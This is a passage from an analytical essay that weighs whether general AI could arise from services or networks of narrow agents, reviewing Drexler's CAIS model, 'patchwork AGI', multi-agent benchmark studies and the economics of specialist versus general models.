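Ngo guesses that Drexler would divide up the overseer too, which would take the argument back to whether such divisions can compete. In Shah's example of how such a division might work, a "plan maker" thinks for an hour and produces a plan, and a "plan executor" takes a plan in progress and carries out the next step. Each has a bounded task, but together they would be generally intelligent.

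The example shows that a general system can have bounded parts, but not that those parts can be specialists. Shah's plan maker is bounded only in time. It has to make plans for things as different as antibiotics and a railway, so it is already general in breadth. "Bounded" and "narrow" are easy to confuse in the CAIS model, but the case for building general ability out of services is much stronger for bounded services than for narrow ones.

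People could coordinate the services instead, as the agency did when it chose a plan. The collection would then be general partly because it includes people. This may be a good way to run things, but it is not evidence that the AI services would be general without them. Ngo also expects people to stop making such decisions over time, since a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on the AI's advice. He says Drexler agrees that handing a company over to AI would be dangerous.

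### How the model has fared

OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after Drexler's report came out. In 2023 Drexler reviewed the report in light of the models that followed. He thought its abstract picture of AI development still fitted quite well, though the technology had turned out very differently from anything he had expected.

He had imagined separate systems for separate services, but one language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He acknowledged that this considerably weakened, but did not destroy, his argument that a single general system would be more complex to build than a set of services. General agents also seemed easier to build than he had thought, and he now considered it likely that people would develop them, even though services had made them less valuable.

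But he also saw support for his account in how people used language models. Developers gave them tools, adapted them to particular jobs and connected them to other models. In his revised view, general ability makes specialists easier to create, because a developer can give a narrow role to a model that already knows a great deal.

Some current products are divided into roles much as Drexler predicted. The diagnostic system Doctorina gives different jobs to four general models. Others use routers, which send easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, or let a main agent hand parts of a job to sub-agents. But these systems often choose a tool or sub-agent by having a general model read a description of each one, so they solve the matching problem with the kind of system that CAIS was supposed to make unnecessary.

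Drexler's predictions about research automation have proved more accurate. AI now does part of the work of developing AI, as METR's estimates of Anthropic's progress suggest. The improvements go into new releases that people train and test, so no system has had to rewrite itself. However, the tools that do this work are mostly general models rather than the collection of specialised research services he described.

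Ngo complained that "service" was a vague word that might stop making sense as AI became more powerful, and it has become harder to apply. A chatbot that translates, writes code and explains tax rules could count as one service or as thousands. If it counts as thousands, the CAIS model's predictions have held up very well, but only because the model no longer rules out a single system that does nearly everything.

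Today's composites are good evidence that dividing up work is useful, but poor evidence that narrow systems can add up to a general one, because their main components were already general. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 came closer to testing this when they combined their skills on the 2024 mathematical olympiad, but they could not take up anything outside mathematics. Testing the strong claim would require a collection that could learn an unfamiliar job even though every part was narrow, including the coordinator and the development service.

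### An archipelago of experts

Ngo also thinks we should expect AGI to resemble our only example of general intelligence, a species of individuals who each pursue open-ended goals. Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, disputes how general those individuals are. He thinks a human expert's mind is more like a collection of specialists, and that AGI could be an "archipelago of experts", a vast number of separate skills with only weak connections between them.

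Kilov is responding to David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, who argued in 2025 that real intelligence does "more with less". Their example is the inverse square law, a single idea that applies to gravity, electricity and sound. They contrasted this with "vast assemblages of diverse calculators", which gain abilities only by adding parts. Kilov replies that most human thinking would not count as intelligent by this standard.

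His first evidence is that people are bad at using an idea in a new setting. In a 1980 experiment, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak had participants read about a general who split up his army and sent it down several roads to capture a fortress. They then asked how a doctor could use rays to destroy a tumour without damaging the healthy tissue around it. The doctor can aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. In one version of the experiment, only 3 of 15 participants found this solution without being told that the story was relevant. In another, the researchers told participants to use the story, and they all solved the problem.

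Experts don't seem to do much better than other people outside their usual work. Kilov cites studies in which neurologists did poorly at diagnosing heart patients, and radiologists were no better than anyone else at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. Surgeons' years of practice didn't predict how well they did on a virtual-reality simulator of keyhole surgery. Chess masters remember positions from real games far better than novices do, but lose most of this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. In bridge and accounting, experts had more trouble than novices adapting to new rules.

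He concludes that experts look flexible mainly because they have seen so many cases. He says that if we call this intelligence in people, we should be willing to call it intelligence in a machine with millions of specialised modules.

The evidence that expertise is narrow is fairly convincing, but it concerns what people can do after training, and much of our reason for calling people general is what they can learn. The surgeon could have become an accountant with the same brain, language and schooling. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell similarly cite evidence that people can take up a new task from spoken instructions in minutes, while other primates need long training by trial and error.

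The tumour experiment also supports them more than Kilov allows. With a hint to use the story, people could apply an idea from a military campaign to a medical problem, so the participants who failed weren't missing a module, and the two areas of knowledge can't be very separate. The same hint would not help a toxicity predictor and a chess engine.

Kilov accepts that some transfer between fields happens, but argues that it usually depends on knowing both fields well. That may be right, and it would explain why a new lawyer takes years to become good, but not how she becomes a lawyer in the first place. A collection of finished skills would fall behind when the work changed, unless it also had something like Drexler's development service to build new ones.

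## Could general ability emerge from a network of agents that nobody designed?

In Drexler's model, people would have to build the collections of services deliberately. In December 2025, five researchers at Google DeepMind suggested in *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) that something similar could emerge without anyone designing it. They call this "patchwork AGI". It would consist of AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task over many steps and can use tools. Each agent would fall short of AGI, which the paper defines as the ability to do any task that people can routinely do. But the agents would have different skills, and by delegating work to each other or paying for it, they could reach AGI as a group before any single system did.

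The human models for this are companies, which Drexler also used, and markets, where prices combine the knowledge of thousands of traders without anyone being in charge. Tomašev and colleagues are most concerned about networks that grow like markets. A network of separately owned agents might become generally capable without anyone noticing, whereas people who deliberately built AGI out of modules would know what they were making.

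### What the network needs

The agents must have different skills. These differences come from training, from the tools each agent can use, and from scaffolding, also called a model's harness. Scaffolding written for one field often makes an agent worse at others, so two agents built on the same model can specialise in different fields.

Agents also have to find each other, perhaps through public directories, and exchange work in a form they can all use. Two standards already help with this. The Model Context Protocol connects AI systems to tools and data, and Agent2Agent connects agents to one another. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such standards may matter as much as the agents' skills.

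The last condition is that delegation is cheap. Suppose an agent can translate a contract itself for $1 or hire a specialist for 60 cents. Hiring only makes sense if finding the specialist, explaining the job and checking the result cost less than 40 cents in total. If these costs stay high, the network will be sparse and general ability will be delayed, but the network could grow very quickly if they fall close to zero.

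The paper's main example is a financial report that none of the four agents involved could produce alone. Agent A, the orchestrator, directs agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts revenue and income from the filings, agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and A turns the results into a summary.

This example shows how skills can combine, but it is some way from AGI. Somebody had to make A the orchestrator, and a bank could build the same thing as a fixed pipeline. A general model with a search tool, a document reader and somewhere to run code could also attempt all four jobs itself.

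### A better orchestrator

Skills might accumulate slowly in a network, or a new orchestrator might suddenly make much better use of existing skills. Suppose a job needs five different agents, and the orchestrator chooses the right one 70% of the time. It makes all five choices correctly in only 17% of jobs (0.7⁵). With an orchestrator that is right 95% of the time, this rises to 77%, even though no agent has improved.

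Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, also thinks that coordination is the main thing missing. He proposes a control layer that draws out the relevant knowledge, checks whether the reasoning supports the answer, keeps track of earlier commitments and decides when to stop. But he would build it on top of large language models, which already have very broad knowledge, so his argument offers little support for the idea that coordination could make narrow systems general.

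A patchwork of agents may not need a central orchestrator. The agents could borrow or buy skills directly from one another, as long as they could find them.

People might supply any skills the network lacked. Tomašev and colleagues admit that this could make the idea trivial, since almost any system is general if a person does the hard parts. They would still count the network as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it set the goals and did the coordinating while people did only narrow or physical tasks. For example, a network that hires a notary to witness a signature could qualify, but not one that relies on a manager to decide what to do next.

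### Would anyone notice?

The proposed sign of patchwork AGI is a network that routinely solves tasks no member can solve alone, across enough cognitive domains to count as general intelligence. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks groups of agents can complete and how quickly new partnerships produce new abilities. They would also look for groups with stable, heavily used connections, because these groups might be turning into "intelligence cores". A sudden jump in a group's problem-solving would matter more if the group was also gathering resources.

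General ability may emerge in a network without a clear moment of arrival. A company can test a single model before releasing it, but a network that nobody designed has no release to provide an obvious point for testing. New abilities may appear gradually as agents form partnerships, on tasks that nobody thought to test, while owners delete, copy and restart the agents involved. Tomašev and colleagues accept that the change may be continuous, in which case overseers would have to watch trends instead of waiting for the network to cross a threshold.

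Solving problems that no member can solve alone isn't enough to make a network an AGI. A car factory does that, and so does a payroll system in which one program reads timesheets, another calculates tax and a third pays the wages. The requirement for breadth therefore has to distinguish AGI from ordinary organisations and software, but Tomašev and colleagues don't say how much breadth is enough.

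Breadth doesn't fully solve the problem either. A large company can do many kinds of work, but mostly because it employs people, who are already general and can retrain. To show that a network's general ability came from the group, we would need to compare the network with its best member, given the same tools and computing power. The network would also have to learn an unfamiliar job without a person supplying the missing skill, just as a collection of services would.

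### Groups against single agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made part of this comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, alone and in four kinds of group. In an independent group, the agents worked separately and the system simply joined their outputs. A centralised group had an orchestrator, a decentralised group debated, and a hybrid group used some of both. Every design had the same tools and prompts, and the single agent got extra rounds of reasoning to make up for working alone.

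| Benchmark | Single agent | Best group reported | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent, work of a junior analyst | 34.9% | 63.1%, centralised | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus, web research | 31.8% | 34.7%, decentralised | +9.2% |
| Workbench, office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4%, decentralised | +5.6% |
| Terminal-Bench, command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0%, independent | +1.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 52.2% | 51.1%, hybrid | −2.1% |
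| PlanCraft, making objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6%, hybrid | −39.1% |

Choosing the best group design for each benchmark makes groups look better than they are overall. Across all the designs and benchmarks, the average change from the single agent's score was −0.3%. The software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks each, so the small differences there mean little. The clear results are the large gain in finance, where all four designs helped, and the large loss in Minecraft, where all four hurt. In Minecraft, the independent groups did worst, scoring 70% lower than the single agent.

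The finance task closely resembles the financial-report example. One agent could study regulation, another company filings and a third the effect on operations, at the same time. A single agent had to follow these leads one after another and didn't get far enough with any of them. In Minecraft, however, each step depends on the last. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised group assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three separate agents, although only the crafting needed one.

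The computing budgets may not have been as equal as Kim and colleagues intended. Single agents and centralised groups had almost the same average success rate, but single agents had about three times as many successes per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models process), which implies that the groups used about three times as many tokens. If so, the groups' losses look even worse, and some of their gain on finance tasks may have come from extra computing.

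Kim and colleagues also conclude that groups help much less once a single agent succeeds at about 45% of tasks. That conclusion requires the gain from adding agents to be smaller where the single agent is already good, and this effect did not hold up in either of their stricter statistical checks. The conclusion is still plausible, because a strong agent leaves less room for improvement. Their most robust result was that tasks suited to single agents tend to suit groups too.

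*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) controlled the budget more directly, by giving single agents and five kinds of group the same number of thinking tokens on questions that require combining several facts. The single agents did as well or better with all three model families, unless the experimenters made it hard enough for them to use the information they were given. Many of the gains credited to teamwork in earlier studies may have come from extra computation.

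Running several agents can still be a good use of extra computing power. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured four agent systems on budgets of up to 100 million tokens. Several improved very quickly at first, but extending a run eventually added less than starting separate runs would have. The separate runs didn't communicate, so the result supports making several attempts rather than collaborating.

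*WybeCoder* (2026), a system for writing programs with proofs that they work, provides stronger evidence for collaboration. It splits a proof into smaller goals and lets its agents share their progress. Giving one group more computing was better than starting a second group until the budget reached about 1,200 calls to the model. For agents working in sequence, that point came at about 22 calls. Proofs suit groups unusually well because they divide into parts that a computer can check.

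### Handoffs and experts

Checks can prevent most of the failures that build up over many handoffs. If a job requires 20 handoffs between agents, and each has a 98% chance of going well, the job succeeds 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). If checks catch and correct nine faults in ten, each handoff fails 0.2% of the time and the job succeeds 96% of the time (0.998²⁰). The job becomes more likely to fail than succeed at 35 handoffs without checks and at 347 with them.

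Real checks may be much less effective. Kim and colleagues report that groups whose agents communicated made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average. If checks caught only that share of the faults in each handoff, the 20-handoff job would succeed about 73% of the time. The calculation also depends on faults being independent and on checks never rejecting good work.

Agents also fail because people organise them badly. In 2025, Mert Cemri and colleagues studied more than 1,600 records of multi-agent runs and found 14 kinds of failure. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the three broad groups these fall into: flaws in the system's design, such as unclear roles; agents misunderstanding each other or working at cross purposes; and inadequate checking. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri's team concluded that better models alone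 would not be enough, because even an organisation of sophisticated individuals can fail badly if its structure is flawed.

The broad types of failure seem to recur. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into six main categories, and a random sample of 50 was enough to find all six. Some failures we might expect from human teams, such as agents flattering each other or refusing to change their minds, were extremely rare.

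A patchwork is supposed to work by sending each task to the agent that does it best, so the most worrying result for it comes from *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026). On machine-learning benchmarks, self-organising teams of equal-status agents scored 6.3–41.1% below their best member. They fell short even when they were told who the expert was, whereas human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is. The AI teams' problem was mostly in using the expertise, so a better directory of agents wouldn't have fixed it.

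### The mathematical case for agents

A position paper from May 2026 argues that groups of agents should nevertheless learn far more efficiently than single models. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI*, picture each kind of task as a thin sheet in a space with many dimensions. The whole space has D dimensions, but each of the K sheets has at most d, which is much smaller. A single model that learns from N examples has to cover the whole space, and its error shrinks roughly as

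N^(−1/D)

A router can instead send each question to an agent that has learned only one sheet. With the examples divided equally, the combined error is roughly

K × (N/K)^(−1/d)

With a million examples, ten kinds of task, 20 dimensions for the whole space and two for each sheet, the single model's error is about 0.50 and the agents' is about 0.03. The agents' advantage grows rapidly with more examples.

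This requires tasks that separate cleanly, a router that almost never makes a mistake, and a single model that can't exploit the structure of the data. The last assumption is the least realistic. Under Liao and colleagues' definition, all the data lies on the thin sheets, so a model doesn't need to learn about the empty space between them. Even a simple program that copied the answer to the most similar known example would usually find one on the right sheet, without agents or a router. The comparison is therefore between a system that uses the structure of the tasks and one that doesn't.

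The paper's other argument, the "Average Trap", is a version of negative transfer between conflicting tasks. But elsewhere the derivation assumes a model large enough to fit all its training data, and such a model may avoid the conflict if it can tell the tasks apart.

Liao and colleagues say that the agents keep an exponential advantage when tasks partly overlap, unless the overlap is complete. That is true only if the target error is very small. In the example, with a target error of 0.1, the agents need about 10⁻¹⁶ times as many examples as the single model by their formula if the tasks don't overlap at all. At 90% overlap, they need about 1.6 times as many. Most office tasks require much of the same language and reasoning, so the 90% case may be more relevant.

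They also claim that there is a best number of agents, because too few can't specialise enough and too many are hard to route between. But both parts of their formula, as written, get worse as agents are added, so the best number is one. The formula could give a higher number only if finer specialisation also made each agent's task simpler.

The paper reports no experiments, and its result for larger networks holds only if the connections between agents are well designed. Liao and colleagues blame the failures of current groups of agents on poor design. If they are right, that is encouraging for engineers who want to build a general system out of agents, but such a system is less likely to emerge from a network nobody designed.

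### Copies and specialists

Most multi-agent systems so far, including those in Kim and colleagues' main experiment, consist of copies of one general model with different instructions. Their finance groups did better because the agents divided the work, not because they had complementary skills. The good finance result and the poor Minecraft result are therefore both weak evidence about how a network of specialists would perform.

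Copies also have a statistical disadvantage. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) considers whether to spend a fixed budget B on one strong agent or divide it among n weaker ones. In a simple version, each agent votes yes or no, and its small advantage over tossing a coin is proportional to its share of the budget raised to the power β. Averaging n independent votes reduces the noise by a factor of √n, so the strength of the group's signal is proportional to

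√n × (B/n)^β = B^β × n^(1/2 − β)

Adding agents helps if β is less than 1/2, meaning that one agent gains relatively little from a bigger budget. But the votes have to be independent. If the correlation between any two votes is 0.2, even an unlimited number of agents does no better than five independent ones. Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, so a second vote from a copy helps less than one from a different model.

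The few tests of mixed teams give conflicting results. Kim and colleagues tried 13 combinations of models on web research. Mixed teams with an orchestrator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams of only the stronger model, while those that used debate scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger member. In the teams with an orchestrator, strong workers mattered more than a strong orchestrator, which is some evidence that a new orchestrator could not transform a network by itself.

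Training a team to work together may make a large difference. In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (2026), a trained team of different models averaged 66.7% on five benchmarks, compared with 48.8% for its best member and 56.0% for a team of copies of one model. Taking the most common answer from repeated attempts by one model gave 55.4%. On a second set of three benchmarks, the mixed team led the copies by only 1.9 points. The mixed teams used their members' differences, but someone had chosen the members and trained them together. The owners of agents that meet in an open market would have no easy way to do that.

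Even the mixed teams consisted of general language models. Tomašev and colleagues mention that digital agents may coordinate better than people, partly because they can be copies of one model and so are less likely to pursue conflicting goals. But their hypothesis also depends on agents having different skills. A chess engine and a protein predictor have very different skills, but neither can explain a problem to the other, so a network that included them would also need agents general enough to understand what each one does.

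## Will users replace general systems with specialists, or use both?

Specialist systems could bring general AI more work or take work away from it. A general agent can do more if it can use a protein predictor when a task needs one. But a chemist who has a good protein predictor has no reason to ask a general model to guess a protein's shape.

### Substitutes and complements

Economists measure this with the cross-price elasticity of demand, which in this case is

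E = (% change in use of the general system) / (% change in the price of the specialist)

Suppose the specialist becomes 10% cheaper. If people then use the general system 2% less, E is +0.2 and the two are substitutes. If they use it 2% more, E is −0.2 and the two are complements.

The same specialist can either raise or lower use of a general model. A drug company might send a general model 1,000 requests a month, 200 about protein shapes and 800 that involve reading papers and planning experiments. When a protein model becomes cheap enough to use, the company sends it the 200 protein requests instead. But the general model can now run the protein model on hundreds of candidates, explain the results and suggest which ones to test. If this leads to 500 new requests a month, the general model's total rises to 1,300 and the two systems are complements for this company. If it leads to only 100,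 the total falls to 900 and they are substitutes.

A specialist is more likely to replace a general system if its output completes the job, like a heart monitor that sounds an alarm. Users are more likely to use both if the specialist's output creates further work that varies from case to case. If that work is always the same, a short program can do it without a general model.

### When a specialist pays for itself

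When both systems can do a task, the choice depends on cost and on how often each makes mistakes. The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't describe a real product. A specialist costs $2 million to build and $0.05 a task to run, and a general model costs $0.50 a task. The specialist saves 45 cents each time, so it pays for itself after about 4.4 million tasks. More generally, the break-even number of tasks is

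n = F / (g − s + e × L)

where F is the cost of building the specialist, g and s are the running costs of the general and specialised systems, e is the share of tasks on which the specialist avoids an error, and L is the cost of an error.

| General model's price | Errors the specialist avoids | Saving per task | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | none | $0.45 | 4.4 million tasks |
| $0.10 | none | $0.05 | 40 million tasks |
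| $0.10 | 1 in 100, at $20 each | $0.25 | 8 million tasks |
| free | 1 in 100, at $20 each | $0.15 | 13.3 million tasks |

Avoiding one error in every hundred tasks is worth 20 cents a task here, so a more accurate specialist can be worth paying for even if the general model is free. If the general model is the more accurate one by the same margin and costs 10 cents a task, the specialist is not worth using, even for free.

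The number of tasks varies widely within one hospital. Ten patients on heart monitors that take a reading every minute produce about 5.3 million readings a year, enough to justify the specialist within a year at the original prices. A hospital that writes 30,000 discharge letters a year would need 148 years to justify one. A company that sold a letter-writing system to 200 such hospitals would need only about nine months, which is one reason specialist software companies exist.

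### How fast does the general model get cheaper?

A fall from $0.50 to $0.10 is modest by recent standards. Using data up to early 2025, Epoch AI found that the price of models reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens and scored 33% on a set of PhD-level science questions. By December 2024, Phi 4, a small general model from Microsoft, cost $0.12 per million tokens and scored 53%.

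These figures exaggerate the savings if newer models use more tokens. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark, which is closer to what a customer pays for a finished task. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on science and maths questions. Their estimate for coding was similar, but so uncertain that the cost might not have fallen at all.

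If its price fell fivefold each year, the general model in the example would go from $0.50 to $0.10 a task in one year, perhaps before the specialist was ready. It would reach the specialist's running cost of $0.05 after about 17 months. To recover $2 million in that time, a company would need about 9.6 million tasks a year. With 5 million a year, it would recover only about half its money, although at fixed prices it would break even in 11 months. The specialist's running cost would probably fall too, since both systems benefit from cheaper chips. But even if it fell as fast, the company would need 7.2 million tasks a year.

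A specialist may keep its price advantage for longer on simple work. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their scores on the science questions, the price of achieving the highest scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, but the price of achieving the lowest fell by a factor of only 1.7. At that slower rate, the general model would take three years to reach $0.10.

A company's AI bill can rise even as each ability gets cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the best available model on a benchmark cost 3 to 18 times more each year, because the best models were larger and reasoned at greater length. Companies also move to better models. *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, by the newsletter writer asator, quotes a finding that the typical intelligence score of models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found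 that the price of economy models halved every 1.1 years and that of mid-priced models every 1.55 years. Both fell much more slowly than the price of a fixed ability. Buyers seem to get part of the improvement through better models rather than lower prices.

None of this protects a specialist that does one unchanging task. It competes with the cheapest general model that can do that task, even if its customers use a much more expensive model for their hardest work.

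### Small models for routine work

Specialists can be small language models as well as scientific systems like AlphaFold. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from NVIDIA, argues that AI agents waste money by sending routine work to large general models. Developers often write long prompts to restrict such a model to a few simple jobs, such as putting a request into a fixed format. They could instead record these calls, group the similar ones and train a small model to take over each group, using 10,000 to 100,000 examples of the large model's output.

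According to the paper, serving a model with 7 billion parameters costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as serving one with 70–175 billion. It estimates that specialised small models could handle about 40%, 60% and 70% of the calls in three open-source agents. The researchers based these estimates on what the agents do, and did not test them by replacing the calls. If 60% of an agent's calls moved to a model that cost a twentieth as much, its bill would fall by 57%, provided all the calls had cost the same. The saving would be smaller if the difficult calls were also the expensive ones.

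A specialist can lose its cost advantage if its servers sit idle. A general model can serve lawyers, programmers and students on the same machines, while a specialist handles only one kind of task. If a small model is ten times cheaper per task at full load but its server is busy only a tenth of the time, and the large model's server is always busy, the two cost the same per task. NVIDIA's researchers accept that this objection may be right in some cases, though they expect better scheduling software to weaken it.

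### Sending each task to the right model

A company can use several models and choose between them with a router or a cascade. A cascade tries a cheap model first and passes the task to an expensive one if the answer isn't good enough. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends a similar arrangement for agents, with small models as the default and large ones for the hardest cases.

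With the prices in the example, suppose a cascade tries every task on the $0.05 model and passes one in five to the $0.50 model. The average cost is $0.05 + 0.2 × $0.50, or $0.15 a task, which saves 35 cents compared with using the $0.50 model for everything. But suppose that in two of every hundred tasks the cascade accepts a wrong answer where the expensive model would have been right, and each error costs $20. The errors then cost an average of 40 cents a task, which is more than the cascade saves, so the company would be better off without it.

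*The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that one cascade, FrugalGPT, matched the best model's performance at up to 98% lower cost. A router called RouteLLM cut costs by 85% on a conversation test but by 45% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. This difference suggests that a company should test a router on its own tasks before counting on the savings.

Usage data give less support to the idea that small models are taking over. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studied 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many models. According to *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, the data show models with under 15 billion parameters losing share while those with 15–70 billion gained. The post questions what this proves. Companies can run small models on their own machines, and that use would not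 appear in OpenRouter's data. Many small models are also general, so a change in their share wouldn't tell us much about specialists.

Buyers don't always choose the cheapest model of a given quality. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open models, which anyone can download and run, cost about 90% less than closed models with the same intelligence score. Yet open models' share of tokens stayed below 30%, according to a passage quoted in whoisnnamdi's *Tokens Aren't Fungible*. Developers of specialist systems may therefore need to offer more than a lower price, such as better results, reliability or a product that fits the customer's existing software.

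The evidence on whether customers use several models at once is mixed. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that many apps on OpenRouter used several, and that some new models mostly attracted new users while others took usage from rivals. Demirer and colleagues found that most firms still concentrated their usage on one model, and thought that those using several were probably experimenting. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* argues that companies add AI suppliers more often than they replace them, and reports that only 11% of enterprise teams changed supplier in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier.

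These studies compare language models with each other, so they don't measure the elasticity between a general model and a specialist like AlphaFold. Demirer and colleagues estimated how use of a model responds to its own price, and found a short-run elasticity just above one. At that elasticity, a 10% price cut would raise use by slightly more than 10% and leave total spending almost unchanged.

### General models that call specialists

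Science has some of the clearest examples of general and specialised AI being used together. In 2025 Kyle Swanson, James Zou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a team of agents based on GPT-4o had designed 92 nanobodies, small antibody fragments, against the virus that causes COVID-19. Guided by a human researcher, the agents built a design process using a protein language model, a version of AlphaFold, and the molecular modelling program Rosetta. In laboratory tests, two of the nanobodies bound better to recent variants of the virus. The general model planned the work, and the specialists made predictions that it couldn't have made well itself. But the experiment didn't test the agents without the specialists, so it can't show how much the specialists added.

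Li and colleagues measured a related effect when they gave agents tools for every type of task instead of one. On two tests of web search, four of the ten models did better with the larger set on at least one test:

| Model | Test | Search tools only | All tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | BrowseComp | 16.2% | 23.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | WebVoyager | 40.0% | 47.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | WebVoyager | 29.2% | 43.1% |
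| Qwen3-Next | WebVoyager | 25.8% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5 | BrowseComp | 45.0% | 27.4% |

The extra tools made GPT-5 much worse, so they complement only a model that can select them at the right times. They were mostly ordinary software and databases. We can expect a good protein model to help in the same way, perhaps more, but this study doesn't test that.

Tools can also reduce the need for a large general model. NVIDIA's position paper mentions Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 by calling other programs. A small model that can use a calculator doesn't need to be good at arithmetic. Cheap specialists could therefore complement small general models and substitute for large ones, even if they increased the use of general AI overall.

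### One training run, many uses

General models have a cost advantage that the break-even example leaves out. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) divides the cost of a model like GPT-4 into a very large fixed cost to train it, a much smaller fixed cost to adapt it to each area of use, and a low running cost for each request. The same initial training run can serve copy editors, programmers and travel agents, so its cost per use falls as more fields use the model. Economists call this an economy of scope, which means that making several products together costs less than making them separately.

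Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. If adapting such a model to one field cost another $2 million, 50 companies that each trained and adapted their own model for a different field would spend $6.6 billion. If they all adapted the same model, the total would be $230 million, or $4.6 million per field.

This advantage matters most in fields that need the same expensive abilities, such as reading and reasoning. It matters little for a weather or protein model, which can do its job without most of what a general model learns. The general model's developer can't always keep the benefit, because small companies can adapt open models like Llama. Competition can also lead developers to pass the savings on to customers. In late 2024, Korinek and Vipra reported that many observers thought the leading developers' prices barely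 covered their running costs.

They worried that the growing cost of training would eventually leave only a few developers. At the time, though, competition was fierce. Sixteen companies had overtaken the original GPT-4, and Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place on a popular leaderboard within 17 months of its founding. The shares of business spending on language models in *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* point in both directions:

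| Developer | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% |
| Google | 7% | 21% |
| All three | 69% | 88% |

OpenAI lost its lead, so its early advantage did not let it take over the market. But the three companies' combined share rose by 19 percentage points. Economies of scope could produce this pattern, with a few companies training the base models and many others adapting them.

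### Where the money goes

Developers of general models earn far more than most specialist firms. In September, Axios cited unnamed sources who said OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, 2026). In August, Reuters reported that Anthropic's annual revenue run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, 2026). Both figures are unaudited annual rates, not revenue earned over a full year.

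Harvey, the legal AI company, said in August 2025 that its annual recurring revenue had passed $100 million, also an unaudited figure. Mobileye, which makes specialised vision chips and software for cars, reported audited revenue of about $1.65 billion for 2024. These figures are for different dates, and Harvey has probably grown since, but even ten times its 2025 figure would be less than 2% of the amount reported for Anthropic.

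These figures don't show that customers prefer general systems for any particular job. General models have a much larger market, and specialists often create value that doesn't appear as revenue. For example, AlphaFold's predictions are free to look up, and Stockfish is free to use. Some revenue is also counted twice, because specialist firms that build on general models pay those models' developers out of their own revenue.

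Business spending is more evenly divided when counted by product rather than by company. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* puts business spending on generative AI in 2025 at $37 billion, including $19 billion on applications. The $19 billion covers products for general office work as well as for fields like law and medicine, so it doesn't measure spending on specialists alone. But it suggests that many customers will pay for a product built around a general model even when they could use the model directly.

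### Specialised versions of general models

Many of these products are hard to classify. A model that a company has adapted to medicine can often still write poems and fix code, so it isn't narrow the way a chess engine is. But if the company sells it only for writing discharge letters, a hospital will treat it as a specialist.

A domain version of this kind can both complement the general model it is built on and substitute for the chatbot that the same developer sells. When the general model gets cheaper, the medical product costs less to run and its maker can sell more of it. But when the general model gets better at medicine, some hospitals may stop paying for the product and use the model directly.

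Adapting a model costs less than building a specialist from scratch, but the adapted model may not outperform general models for long. Suppose adapting a model to discharge letters costs $200,000 and saves 5 cents a letter in corrections, and the next general model writes equally good letters six months later. The developer would have to process 4 million letters in those six months to recover the cost. The company with 200 hospital customers would process only 3 million, so it would lose $50,000 on the extra training.

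Other parts of the product can last longer. Korinek and Vipra point out that companies often have the specialised data that a general model needs, such as a hospital's records of past treatments or a factory's records of faults. With permission, a maker of medical software can use the hospital's records to adapt and test each new model. It can also keep its connections to the hospital's other systems when it replaces the model. The records and connections may be worth more to the software maker than any one round of training, because a new general model doesn't make them obsolete.

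## Does abundant narrow AI hasten general AI or put it off?

When a hospital buys specialised software to write its discharge letters, part of the fee may go to the company whose general model the software runs on, which helps pay for the next general model. If the software doesn't need a general model, that company loses a customer. Thousands of such purchases could hasten general AI or delay it. Specialised systems could also help build it.

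### How specialists could help

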